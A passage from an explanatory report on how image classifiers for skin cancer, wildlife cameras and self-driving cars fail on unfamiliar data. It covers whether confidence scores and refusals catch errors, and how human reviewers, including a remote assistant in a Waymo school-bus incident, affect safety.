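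Results on skin tone conflict. Li and colleagues found an average difference of only 0.4 points, which was not statistically significant, though three detectors missed people with light skin significantly more often. An earlier study by Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, cited by Khoshkdahan and colleagues, found more misses among people with darker skin. The difference may depend on the detector and the pictures, so a carmaker would have to measure it for its own system. Unlike these research detectors, a complete car would also have several frames and perhaps radar to work with.

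### Animals at unfamiliar camera sites

Wildlife cameras make distribution shift easy to study because each one photographs the same background for months. If most of the badger pictures in a collection show the same fallen tree, the classifier may learn to associate the tree with badgers. Cameras also take bursts of nearly identical pictures. A random split can put pictures from the same burst in both the training and test sets, so the classifier is tested on near-copies of pictures it was trained on.

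In *Democratising Camera Trap AI*, Fergus, Stephens and colleagues (2026) present a detector for British mammals and birds that found 96.5% of the animals in its validation pictures. They say that these pictures came from the same sites and cameras as the training pictures, and that they have not yet tested the detector at new sites. Earlier studies they cite did test other models at new sites. The accuracy of a model trained on American pictures dropped to 81.8% on the same species in Canada, while one tested at 227 separate camera stations in Gabon reached 90%.

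One remedy is to find the animal first and classify only that part of the picture, which removes most of the background. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) cites evidence that this improves accuracy, but cropping doesn't solve the problem. *SatoyamaCT* (Inoshita, Hisayama and colleagues, 2026) used cropped pictures of animals from three regions of Japan, training a classifier on two regions and testing it on the third. Accuracy was 84% in Mie and 82% in Shizuoka, but 59% in Wakayama, where it ranged from 47% to 66% across the main camera positions. A stronger network raised accuracy to 80% in Wakayama and over 95% in the other two regions, leaving a gap of about 16 points.

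These figures compare only unseen regions, so they don't show how much lower accuracy was than at familiar sites. The mix of species may also explain part of the gap. Mie has mostly raccoon dogs, while Wakayama has many deer and wild boar, and in Wakayama the classifier labelled some boars, hares and raccoon dogs as deer. The classifier also tended to assign species missing from its training data to one of its five classes, as a skin classifier must do with a cancer it wasn't trained on.

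Training a model on pictures from the site itself does not guarantee better results there either. In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (2026), the model trained this way did more than 10% worse at six cameras than the same kind of model without that training. The researchers traced this to a severe shift between training and test pictures, such as from mostly day to mostly night.

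An unfamiliar animal can cause a detection system to fail in unexpected ways. In 2017, Volvo told Australia's public broadcaster, ABC, that its animal detection system struggled with kangaroos. Volvo had developed the system in Sweden, where moose are the main animal hazard. The software used the ground as a reference for distance, so a kangaroo in mid-hop appeared farther away than it was, then closer when it landed. Engineers could not have found this problem by testing the system on pictures of standing kangaroos, however many they collected.

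### Testing on transformed images

Testers can look beyond the original test set by altering its pictures. They darken, blur or rotate a picture, or add rain to it, and check whether the classifier still gives the right label. The correct label carries over from the original, so 1,000 pictures and 20 alterations produce 20,000 tests without further labelling. (They are not 20,000 independent tests, because they still show only the original 1,000 scenes.)

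Testing classifiers in new conditions can expose differences that ordinary testing misses. *Image classifiers in automated vehicles*, a thesis from Utrecht University, compares a standard network with one that uses Monte Carlo dropout, a method that runs the network many times with random parts switched off to see how much its answers vary. The network using Monte Carlo dropout coped better with new conditions, but a traditional test set could not detect this difference.

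A wrong answer on a realistic altered picture proves that the classifier has a weakness, but right answers prove only that it can handle those alterations to those pictures. The human-vision limits described earlier can help testers decide how strong an alteration should be, but testers still have to think of the alteration themselves. Darkening a daytime photograph doesn't add headlight glare, and few testers would have thought of adding reflective strips to a pedestrian's knees.

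### Proving that small changes cannot alter a label

Formal verification replaces a sample of altered pictures with a mathematical proof about all of them. The verifier starts with one image x and a limit ε on how much each pixel value may change. It tries to prove that

label(x′) = label(x) for every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for all i.

A common method calculates the lowest and highest value that each part of the network can take and carries these limits through to the output. A toy network with two pixels, x₁ and x₂, shows how this works. It calculates

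a = x₁ + x₂

b = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

m = a − 2b − 0.5

and answers "pedestrian" if m is above 0. For an image with both pixels at 0.5, m is 0.5. If each pixel may change by 0.05, a is at least 0.9 and b is at most 0.1, so m is at least 0.9 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.2. The label can't change.

If each pixel may change by 0.1, a is at least 0.8 and b is at most 0.2, so the lower limit for m is 0.8 − 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, and the proof fails. The label still can't change, because the true minimum of m is 0.1. No image gives both the lowest a and the highest b, since the lowest a requires both pixels to be dark and the highest b requires the first to be bright. Exact methods can find the true minimum by checking the possible combinations, but the number of combinations grows so quickly with network size that this is often impractical. Faster methods are less precise and leave many true claims unproved.

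A successful proof covers only one image and its close neighbours, but within that range it is stronger than any number of tests. It shows that the label stays the same, not that the label is correct. A proof for a photograph of a woman in black covers slightly brighter and noisier versions of that photograph, but not a photograph of the same woman wearing reflective strips, because the strips change a few pixels by far more than ε. Verification is useful against small disturbances and some deliberate attacks, but it can't show that a detector will work in a new city.

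### Estimating performance by situation

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, divide the operating conditions into situations, such as rain at night, and keep a separate estimate for each. If a detector has found r people and missed s in a situation, then

estimated sensitivity = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2).

With no data, the estimate is 50% and the uncertainty is 1. As results accumulate, they outweigh this starting point and the uncertainty approaches 0. Herd and colleagues applied the formulas to a YOLO detector and a large public dataset of American driving images.

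| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated sensitivity | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All situations together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

Only 22 of the 24,650 people appeared in fog at dawn or dusk. If the detector had missed all 22, its overall sensitivity would have fallen by just 0.02 percentage points. If the 22 people are treated as independent cases, the true sensitivity in such fog probably lies between 10% and 44%, well below the overall figure. Herd and colleagues give this as an example of a situation that needs more testing because the uncertainty is high, but the data already justify keeping a car that relies on this detector out of such fog. Some of the 22 may come from the same few pictures, though, in which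 case the range should be wider.

Separate estimates also let an engineer predict sensitivity in a new place, by multiplying the sensitivity in each situation by the share of encounters that happen in that situation there and adding up the results. In a city where 10% of encounters with pedestrians happened in fog at dawn or dusk, and the rest had the same sensitivity as the whole collection, overall sensitivity would be 0.9 × 65.3% + 0.1 × 25% ≈ 61%. This assumes that fog in the new city affects the detector in the same way, which is a weaker assumption than that the two cities have the same weather.

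When the car is unsure which situation it is in, the method divides the evidence between the possible situations. If fog has a probability of 80%, a miss counts as 0.8 of a miss in fog and 0.2 in clear weather. In a simulation with known failure rates, the estimates approached the true values over 5,000 trials. The simulation checks the arithmetic but not whether real situations are as uniform as the method assumes. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that a miss counts the same whether the person is right in front of the car or far away, and that people in dark clothing at night may form a dangerous group inside an acceptable situation. Dividing the situations more finely helps, but ten conditions with three values each would give 59,049 situations, most with hardly any data. The method also gives no estimate for a situation that nobody has defined, such as a hopping kangaroo.

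### What would settle the matter

Evidence that results carry over to new settings would favour the outcome view. If results in one city, broken down by light, weather and type of road user, reliably predicted results in the next, a company would have less need to argue from first principles. Waymo's lower injury rates in several cities are some evidence that results carry over, though the company chose those cities and expanded there gradually. Crash records can also correct an average that overstates safety, as the comparison on unlit roads did, but only after the cars have been sold.

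Most of the failures above occurred in conditions that a careful team could have listed beforehand, which supports the use of structured arguments. A reasonable list of hazards would include darkness, children, hidden legs, a new camera and darker skin, and a team that had to show evidence for each would have noticed what was missing. The kangaroo failure was harder to foresee, because a safety case for Australia would surely have mentioned kangaroos but perhaps not how hopping confuses an estimate of distance.

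For a direct comparison, developers would have to publish, before release, the performance they expect in each situation and why. Independent researchers could then check whether these predictions match results in use better than the simpler prediction that the old average will hold. For cars, researchers would need records of how far the cars drive in each situation as well as where they crash. Wildlife projects could make the comparison with little extra effort by keeping all images from some camera sites out of the training data.

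Skin clinics would need to record skin tone and camera type, and follow up the patients they clear. To be 95% confident that sensitivity on darker skin is above 90%, a tester needs 29 confirmed cancers with no misses. At an invented rate of 5 cancers per 1,000 patients with darker skin, the tester would need about 5,800 such patients. Skin Analytics reports more than 250,000 patients. If a tenth of them had darker skin, they would have about 125 cancers at the same rate. That would be enough if clinics had recorded skin tone and traced the cancers that DERM missed.

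## Whether a classifier's confidence reveals its errors

A classifier that does badly on new roads or new patients could still be safe if its confidence dropped whenever it was wrong, because rejecting low-confidence images would then remove the errors. Supporters of the third view depend on this, and so does any clinic that sends only low-confidence cases to a person. Confidence reveals many errors on images like those in the training set, but it often fails to do so on unfamiliar images.

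### How a wrong label gets a high score

Suppose a network has two classes, mole and melanoma. It calculates a number for each, and the difference m between the two numbers determines the score for "mole":

score = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ).

An m of 0 gives a score of 50%, 4 gives 98.2% and 8 gives 99.97%. The usual training loss is −ln(score of the correct class), which keeps falling as the score approaches 1. Training therefore keeps raising m for moles that the network already labels correctly, and the network can become overconfident, meaning that its scores exceed the share of answers it gets right.

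A large m doesn't mean that the training images included anything like the image being classified, as shown by the earlier coffee stain, which scored 0.99 for "mole". In *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023) tested a skin classifier on images from a New York hospital that had supplied none of its training images. Some of the hospital's malignant lesions were smaller, brighter and rounder than those in the training set, and the classifier confidently labelled them benign. The researchers call such errors silent failures because the score doesn't reveal them.

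Shortcuts can also produce high confidence scores. Koole, Guo and Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty Identifies Difficult Samples Across Methods*, noticed that nearly all the harmless lesions with the most confident labels had a clinician's measurement marker beside them. Their networks apparently associated the marker with harmless lesions, the reverse of the ruler shortcut described earlier. The networks could therefore confidently label a melanoma as benign if it had a marker beside it. Koole and colleagues saw this pattern by eye and did not measure its effect.

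### Why calibration doesn't solve this

Calibration, like negative predictive value, depends on how common cancer is. Suppose a classifier gives 1,000 lesions a 95% score for "benign", and 950 of them are benign. In a clinic where the ratio of cancers to benign lesions is three times as high, lesions with that score would include 150 cancers for every 950 benign lesions. "Benign" would then be right only 86% of the time, even if each kind of lesion looked exactly as it did before.

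When the images themselves change, the size and even the direction of the error in a model's confidence are hard to predict. *Convolutional, State-Space and Transformer Liver-Tumor Segmentation Models Trained on Hepatocellular Carcinoma* reports that two models for outlining liver tumours were overconfident on one outside collection of scans and underconfident on another, so no single correction would have worked on both collections.

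Even a perfectly calibrated classifier's confidence may not reveal its errors. If 6% of patients have cancer, a classifier that gives every patient a 94% score for "benign" is perfectly calibrated, but the 60 patients in every 1,000 who have cancer get the same score as everyone else. Refusing to classify low-scoring images works only if wrong answers score lower than right ones.

Temperature scaling, a common way to improve calibration, divides m by a constant. Dividing by 2 lowers a score of 98.2% to 88.1% but leaves the lesions in the same order, so a clinic that refuses the lowest-scoring fifth refuses the same lesions as before. With more than two classes, the order can change slightly. In tests on small photographs from 100 classes, *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) found that temperature scaling greatly improved calibration but did not help to pick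 out the errors.

### Refusals on familiar images

Koole and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that refusing to classify uncertain images can reduce errors on skin lesions. They pooled 92,092 images from 18 sources, trained networks with five methods of estimating uncertainty, and tested them on 5,920 images. An ensemble of separately trained networks was wrong about malignancy on 7.4% of the test images when it classified all of them. Refusing the fifth with the highest entropy lowered the error rate on the rest to 2.5%. By these figures, the refused images included about 320 of the 438 errors, or 73%.

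For each method, Koole and colleagues counted how many of the other four mislabelled an image. Entropy rose with this count but fell when all four were wrong, which was also when overconfidence was highest. Refusals therefore caught ambiguous lesions but tended to miss misleading ones, so the remaining errors were not a random sample.

*Hybrid Ensemble of Segmentation-Assisted Classification and GBDT for Skin Cancer Detection* (2025) reports more encouraging results. Most of the system's errors had low confidence, so a confidence threshold could catch them. The number of high-confidence errors evidently depends on the system and the images.

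More elaborate measures of uncertainty have mostly failed to beat the highest class score. Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, compared several on familiar photographs of animals and vehicles by calculating the probability that a measure rates a randomly chosen error as more uncertain than a randomly chosen correct answer, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The result was 0.923 for both the highest class score and entropy, and 0.822 for the distance from typical training images. Combining all three gave 0.881, worse than the highest class score alone.

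Another way to detect errors is to make small changes to an image and see whether the label changes. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) found that, for every family of networks they tried, this check detected errors less well than the classifier's highest score did, and took 8 to 15 times as much computing. The check did better on images that somebody had altered to deceive the classifier, where the highest score was misleading because the attack raised the score of the wrong class. An attacker who knows about the check can evade it, but in these tests fewer than one in ten of the attacks that evaded it still changed the label.

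### Confidence under distribution shift

Bungert and colleagues compared nine confidence scores on four medical tasks. They removed images one at a time, starting with those that had the lowest confidence scores, and averaged the error rate on the remaining images over all the steps. The table gives the results for magnified skin photographs, with the highest class score as the confidence score.

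| Test images | Average error rate |
|---|---|
| From the same sources as the training images | 0.5% |
| From a different hospital | 0.8% |
| Blurred, noisy or otherwise degraded | 0.9% |
| Types of lesion missing from the training set | 49% |

A change of hospital or a poorer picture did little harm on average, but on new types of lesion the classifier's error rate averaged about 50%. That average includes the steps at which only the most confident answers remained, so refusing more images would not have solved the problem. The best of the nine scores reduced the average only to 45.5%. The test was severe because it contained only two types of lesion, both new, but a clinic can't prevent new types from appearing.

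Later studies have found the same weakness elsewhere. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested classifiers for satellite images by refusing the least confident 10% of their answers. The resulting gain in accuracy shrank to zero as the images became more distorted. For the most overconfident networks, refusing answers lowered accuracy, because the refused answers were right more often than the ones kept.

*Picking the Right Image to Classify* (2026) tested ways to choose, from several photographs patients had taken of the same skin problem, one that the classifier would label correctly. Perfect choices would have raised F1, a measure that combines misses and false alarms, by about 20 percentage points. Choosing the photograph with the highest classifier confidence was the best of four simple methods, but it achieved only a small part of that gain.

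General-purpose AI models' ratings of their own confidence are also a poor guide to their errors. In *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash Preview agreed with a panel of dermatologists in 67% of the cases to which it gave the top confidence rating, and GPT-4o-mini in 47%. Their ratings were hardly lower on cases that the dermatologists found uncertain. The researchers advise clinics not to use these ratings to decide which patients to refer. The findings may not apply to a classifier built for skin lesions, because its scores are calculated differently.

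### A skin classifier that refuses doubtful lesions

In *Uncertainty-Aware and Explainable Ensemble Deep Learning Framework for Multi-Class Skin Lesion Classification*, Islam and Ferdouse (2026) average the scores of three networks for seven types of lesion. Their system answers only if the highest score is at least 70% and the entropy, calculated with natural logarithms, is below 1.0. The entropy condition adds little because, with seven classes, it can only rule out answers whose highest score is between 70% and about 75%.

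The system gave a label for 1,508 images, and 96% of those labels were right. Islam and Ferdouse don't state its coverage, but they tested it on a fifth of HAM10000, a public collection of 10,015 images, so coverage was about 75%. They also don't report its accuracy without refusals, so the benefit of refusing is unknown.

They do report melanomas separately, but only the 150 on which the system answered. According to their table, the system recognised 92% of these, or 138. (They give 86% in the text, which is the table's figure for F1.) It labelled 10 of the other 12 as ordinary moles, each with a score of at least 70%. The error rate for melanomas was therefore about 8%, twice the overall rate.

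They don't say how many melanomas the system withheld. HAM10000 contains 1,113 melanomas, so a fifth would include about 223, and the system must have withheld about 73 of them. It would then have recognised only 62% of the melanomas by itself. Withholding a third of them is good if a dermatologist finds them afterwards, but the 96% accuracy doesn't show that the system withheld so many.

The 96% may also be too high, because pictures of the same lesion may be in both the training and test sets. HAM10000 has several pictures of some lesions, and Islam and Ferdouse describe no step that kept all pictures of a lesion in one set. *Confidence-Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) removed the repeats from HAM10000, which left 7,470 images.

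### Lesions that networks and dermatologists both get wrong

A classifier's refusal to label an image helps only if the person who takes over does better. Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, trained five networks on a public collection of skin images with eight diagnoses. All five mislabelled the same 823 images. If every image had been equally difficult, chance would have produced no more than about three. Six dermatologists, each with over 20 years' experience, then diagnosed 190 of the 823 and 80 images that every network had labelled correctly, without knowing the true diagnoses.

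| | All networks right | All networks wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists' diagnoses that were correct | 66% | 30% |
| Sensitivity for melanoma | 90% | 53% |
| Specificity for melanoma | 88% | 65% |
| Agreement between dermatologists (1 = complete) | 0.46 | 0.28 |

Of 58 melanomas in the difficult group, the majority diagnosis was melanoma for 31 and something benign for 21. The comparison is between the hardest images and images that were easy for the networks, so it exaggerates the difference a clinic would see between refused and answered cases. Cino and colleagues also did not test whether the networks' confidence was low on the difficult images.

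Even so, the results undermine the assumption that a specialist can settle any case the software can't. The earlier cost matrix can show how much this matters. It counted a missed cancer as 20, an unneeded biopsy as 1 and a referral as 0.3. If a dermatologist misses 47% of cancers and sends 35% of harmless lesions for biopsy, a referral costs

0.3 + p × 0.47 × 20 + (1 − p) × 0.35 = 0.65 + 9.05p,

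where p is the probability of cancer. At p = 1/21, clearing the lesion or booking a biopsy each costs 0.95, but a referral costs 1.08. At every other probability, too, either clearing or a biopsy is cheaper than a referral. If a clinic could identify lesions as hard as these, it should not simply send the same photograph to a dermatologist.

The dermatologist needs new information. The six dermatologists judged 18 of the 270 images too poor to diagnose, and poor images were more common in the difficult group. The dermatologist can take a new photograph and, if it is no clearer, examine the patient or take a biopsy.

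### Training a monitor on the classifier's losses

A score threshold can't catch confident errors, so Scholz, Hauer and colleagues used the classifier's loss instead in *Improvement of Rejection for AI Safety through Loss-Based Monitoring* (2022). They ran a trained classifier on labelled images that it had not trained on and calculated its loss for each. Confident errors have a high loss. If a wrong class scores 99%, the correct class scores at most 1%, so the loss is at least −ln 0.01 ≈ 4.6, compared with 0.01 for a correct answer with a 99% score. A second network, the monitor, learned to recognise high-loss images from the pictures alone and rejected them before the classifier gave an answer.

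They tested it on German traffic signs and compared it with refusing every sign whose highest score was below 80%.

| | No refusals | Loss-based monitor | Score threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90.5% | 53.2% | 82.9% |
| Wrong | 9.5% | 2.1% | 2.3% |
| Refused | 0% | 44.7% | 14.8% |
| Selective risk | 9.5% | 3.8% | 2.7% |

The monitor left slightly fewer errors than the threshold but refused three times as many signs, and its remaining answers were less reliable. It refused so many partly because the researchers had counted any image as high-loss if the correct class scored below 99.5%. It also refused every example of three rare types of sign. But it caught errors at all levels of confidence, while the threshold missed every error made with more than 80% confidence.

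These were small networks, and Scholz and colleagues cite other work that reached an error rate below 1% with the same type of network, partly by preparing the images better. For that classifier, better training would have helped more than either method of refusing. Other developers train the classifier and its refusal rule together, for example by adding "refuse" as an extra class. *Survey on Leveraging Uncertainty Estimation Towards Trustworthy Deep Neural Networks* (Hasan, Abdar and colleagues, 2023) describes this approach. Researchers are still working on the problem of confident errors, and *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) presents a newer attempt to catch them.

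### Groups that benefit less from refusals

Refusals can make a classifier less fair. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) cites research in which refusals widened the accuracy gap between groups, and warns that they can even lower accuracy for the group that already has the worst results. The next table shows how this can happen, using invented figures for 100 patients in each group.

| | Well-represented group | Under-represented group |
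|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without refusals | 90% | 80% |
| Right answers refused | 2 | 35 |
| Wrong answers refused | 8 | 5 |
| Accuracy on the remaining answers | 88 of 90, or 98% | 45 of 60, or 75% |

In the second group, the classifier has low confidence in many correct answers and high confidence in most of its errors. If it refuses to answer when its confidence is low, it withholds mainly correct answers. Patients in this group who get an answer are then more likely to get a wrong one than if the classifier had never refused.

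Kalita and Singh showed that scarce training data can lead to stable errors. They removed 98% of the bird and cat pictures from a training set. The network then recognised only 9% of birds and cats, but its labels for them stayed the same after 82% of small changes to the pictures, so a check for unstable labels would have missed most of the errors. On eye scans, they reduced a similar problem by adjusting the networks' scores to account for how common each condition was in the training and test sets. The networks then recognised 53% of scans with drusen (deposits under the retina), up from 14%.

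Low uncertainty in a group can also be misleading. Koole and colleagues found that the networks' predictions had lower entropy on darker skin, but their test set contained almost no cancers on the darkest skin type and only three to six on each of the next two darkest types. Harmless lesions tend to have low entropy, so the result is not evidence that the networks would recognise cancer on darker skin.

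### What a claim about refusals must include

Suppose a classifier examines 1,000 lesions, of which 60 are cancers. It gives an answer for 900 and classifies 98% of those correctly, so it makes 18 errors. Its coverage and accuracy are the same whether those errors are all false alarms, in which case it misses no cancers, or all misses, in which case it misses 30% of the cancers.

A developer can remove the ambiguity by publishing six counts, shown here for one version of the second case.

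| | Flagged | Cleared | Withheld | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 22 | 18 | 20 | 60 |
| No cancer | 0 | 860 | 80 | 940 |

A reader can calculate the coverage, the accuracy and the misses from these. The classifier missed 18 of the 40 cancers on which it answered, or 45%, which is even worse than 30%. The 30% is also correct only if a dermatologist finds all 20 of the withheld cancers, so the developer needs to report how many the dermatologist found.

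The developer should publish the same six counts for each important group of patients and for images from clinics that supplied no training data. It also needs to publish results without refusals, to show what the refusals achieved, and results for a simple threshold on the highest score at the same coverage, to show whether a more complicated monitor was worth building.

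## Whether handing over to a person makes the outcome safer

The case for referring doubtful lesions to a dermatologist and the case for human authority both assume that she will judge the lesions at least as well as she would have without the software. Experiments on doctors show that this often isn't true, because the software's answers, and even its refusals to answer, change how people decide.

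One reason is automation bias, which means relying too much on a system's output. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, says researchers first described it in aviation. Another reason is loss of vigilance, a decline in attention among people who watch for something rare. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a moving pointer for occasional double jumps, and they missed more of them after the first half hour. Automation bias mainly affects doctors who review labels, and loss of vigilance mainly affects drivers who supervise a car, like the Uber operator in Tempe.

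### Doctors who see a wrong answer

The review's clearest estimate of automation bias comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly, suggestion right | Rated correctly, suggestion wrong |
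|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. The gap between their accuracy with right and wrong suggestions probably overstates the harm done by wrong ones, because right suggestions may have helped them with the other mammograms.

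For skin lesions, the best-known experiment is *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, by Tschandl, Rinner, Kittler and colleagues (2020). The 302 participants, more than half of them qualified dermatologists, diagnosed pictures of lesions alone and then again with a network's scores for seven diagnoses. Their accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0%. In a further test with 155 participants, wherever the network had been right, the researchers altered its scores so that a random wrong diagnosis ranked first. The median gain of 9.5 percentage points became a loss of 6.3 points, and participants at every level of experience were susceptible to the false scores.

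Experts who were confident in their first diagnosis were usually right and gained nothing from the scores. Yet when the network disagreed with them, they changed their diagnosis in about 30% of cases. Tschandl and colleagues suggest that confident experts should ignore the software or not use it.

On average, AI assistance does more good than harm. *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis*, a meta-analysis of 12 studies, found that clinicians at every level of training did better with AI, though dermatologists gained least. There is much less evidence from real clinics. *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics* (Laiouar-Pedari, Kühn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies that collected data from patients during normal care. Only one reported both sensitivity and specificity for dermatologists who used AI.

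| In that study | Sensitivity for melanoma | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists alone | 84.2% | 72.1% |
| AI alone | 81.6% | 88.9% |
| Dermatologists with AI | 91.9% | 83.7% |

The study included only 38 melanomas, so the gain in sensitivity amounts to finding about three more of them. The gain in specificity is better supported because it amounts to about 22 fewer false alarms among 190 other lesions.

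An average gain in performance doesn't settle whether a person should have the final say, because the person is there to catch the software's errors. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, reports an automation-bias rate of 7%, counting cases in which wrong AI advice overturned a correct assessment. Time pressure did not make these cases more frequent, but it appeared to worsen their effect on performance.

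The label may also be less informative to the doctor than it seems. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* followed the first 1,230 lesions that specialist clinics saw after an AI assessment. The software was highly sensitive to cancer, but the diagnosis it gave the dermatologist matched the pathologist's in only 28.6% of cases. One reason may be that the software is designed to be cautious. It may label a lesion "melanoma" when it estimates only a 5% chance of melanoma, and the dermatologist sees the label without the percentage. A dermatologist who takes such labels literally will order too many biopsies, while one who has seen dozens of false alarms may start to ignore the labels.

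### What doctors do when the software withholds an answer

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested whether hiding the software's wrong answers counters automation bias. The study involved 259 clinicians in nine US states and concerned heart and lung conditions, not skin. Its 45 cases were hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, which can be caused by pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, alone or together. Each condition has its own standard treatment, so the clinicians made three treatment decisions per patient.

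Each clinician handled nine cases and decided the first three without AI. For the other six, 125 clinicians saw the AI's score for every condition. For the remaining 134 clinicians, the researchers withheld some of the scores. The researchers knew the true diagnoses and withheld every wrong prediction, along with a few right ones to imitate an imperfect filter. In place of a withheld score, these clinicians saw a message that the model deferred to them.

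The table covers only the decisions for which the filter had marked the AI's prediction as potentially harmful.

| | No AI | All predictions shown | Harmful predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding predictions recovered some of the lost accuracy and brought unneeded treatments back to about the level without AI, but it did not reduce missed treatments. Clinicians missed 42% of needed treatments, about as many as when they saw the wrong predictions and 11 percentage points more than when they worked without AI.

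Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken a missing score as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, or may have concentrated on the conditions whose scores they could see. Before starting, everyone in this group had to tick a box confirming that a withheld score meant neither yes nor no, so a simple instruction was evidently not enough.

Developers usually evaluate refusals by simulation, assuming that a doctor who gets no answer from the AI decides as if there were no AI. In this experiment, such a simulation would have predicted 31 missed treatments per 100 patients who needed one, but doctors actually missed 42.

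The result may not apply fully to skin clinics. In the hospital cases, the AI withheld some answers about a patient and showed others, whereas a skin classifier that defers on a lesion gives no answer about it. Jabbour and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Bondi and colleagues on a conservation task, in which the AI showed either everything or nothing, and deferral did reduce the harm from wrong predictions. The hospital result is more worrying when a patient has two suspicious moles and the software labels one but defers on the other, because the dermatologist might then look less carefully at the unlabelled mole.

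### How far a car travels before a driver takes over

At 50 km/h a car covers about 14 metres a second, and hard braking takes about another 14 metres. If a pedestrian appears d metres ahead, the time left to start braking is therefore

(d − 14) / 14 seconds.

| Distance to the pedestrian | Time left to start braking |
|---|---|
| 30 metres | 1.1 seconds |
| 60 metres | 3.3 seconds |
| 100 metres | 6.1 seconds |

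In a simulator study by Eriksson and Stanton (2017), drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control from an automated car when there was no emergency. At 50 km/h, the car would travel about 26 metres before the quickest driver took over and about 360 metres before the slowest did. People respond faster when the danger is obvious, so the longest times don't apply to emergencies. But a driver can grip the wheel before understanding what is happening on the road.

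Even the quickest of these drivers would take over too late to avoid a pedestrian 30 metres ahead. The times also all start from a request to take over. Without that request, the driver has to notice the pedestrian after perhaps hours in which the car needed no help.

### The school bus in Austin

A remote assistant usually has more time than a driver. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin, Texas, approached a school bus that was picking up children on the other side of the road. The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms extended, so Texas law required traffic to stop. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop, according to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

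Three other cars then passed the bus. The Waymo's software sent a question to a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by, and the assistant answered "No". The Waymo drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. The car behind followed, and there was no crash.

The car had stopped correctly and could safely have stayed where it was, but handing the decision to a human assistant led to a violation. The NTSB is still investigating, so it isn't yet known whether the assistant had a poor view, misread the picture or answered too quickly.

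The earlier threshold formula shows how reliable such an answer has to be. Suppose that driving past a bus that is loading children is 1,000 times as bad as waiting needlessly (the ratio is invented). The car should move only if the chance that the signals are active is below 1 in 1,001. An assistant whose "No" was wrong one time in 200 would not be reliable enough, even if the software alone were wrong far more often. Waymo could require a second assistant to agree, or keep the car waiting until the bus drives off.

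The other five vehicles that passed the bus did no better. Waymo's chief safety officer told CBS News (*NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*) that the company was confident its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers, who had committed more than 10,000 school bus passing violations a year in the district. Checking that claim would require the number of violations per school bus encounter for both Waymo's cars and human drivers.

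Waymo already knew that its cars sometimes stopped for a school bus and then set off too early. It described this defect in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed in December, and said that all affected cars had received new software by 17 November. The Austin incident happened eight weeks after that date.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall has fixed the defect, because most of the reported incidents had occurred after the update. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, as The Straits Times reported in *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. NHTSA's notice concerns the software and doesn't mention remote assistants, though NHTSA could also examine their role in the later incidents. In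 the January case, a person gave the wrong answer, although better software might have kept the car still.

### Clinics, cars and wildlife photographs

The person who takes over has different advantages in each setting.

| | Skin clinic | Car | Wildlife photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time pressure | Days overall, but often minutes per case | Seconds for a driver; longer for a remote assistant if the car has stopped | Usually none |
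| What the person can add | The patient's history, an examination, a biopsy | A driver's own view of the road; a remote assistant mostly has the car's cameras | Other pictures from the same burst, knowledge of the site |
| Workload | Many similar lesions, few of them cancers | Long periods with nothing to do | Thousands of pictures |
| Likely failure | Accepting a wrong label | Reacting too late | Accepting a wrong species to save effort |

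Wildlife reviewers have the most time for each decision, but they also have the most decisions to make. In the earlier example of 100,000 photographs, a threshold of 0.9 left 30,000 for a person to label. If the software shows its best guess for each one, the reviewer can agree with a click but has to search a list of species to disagree.

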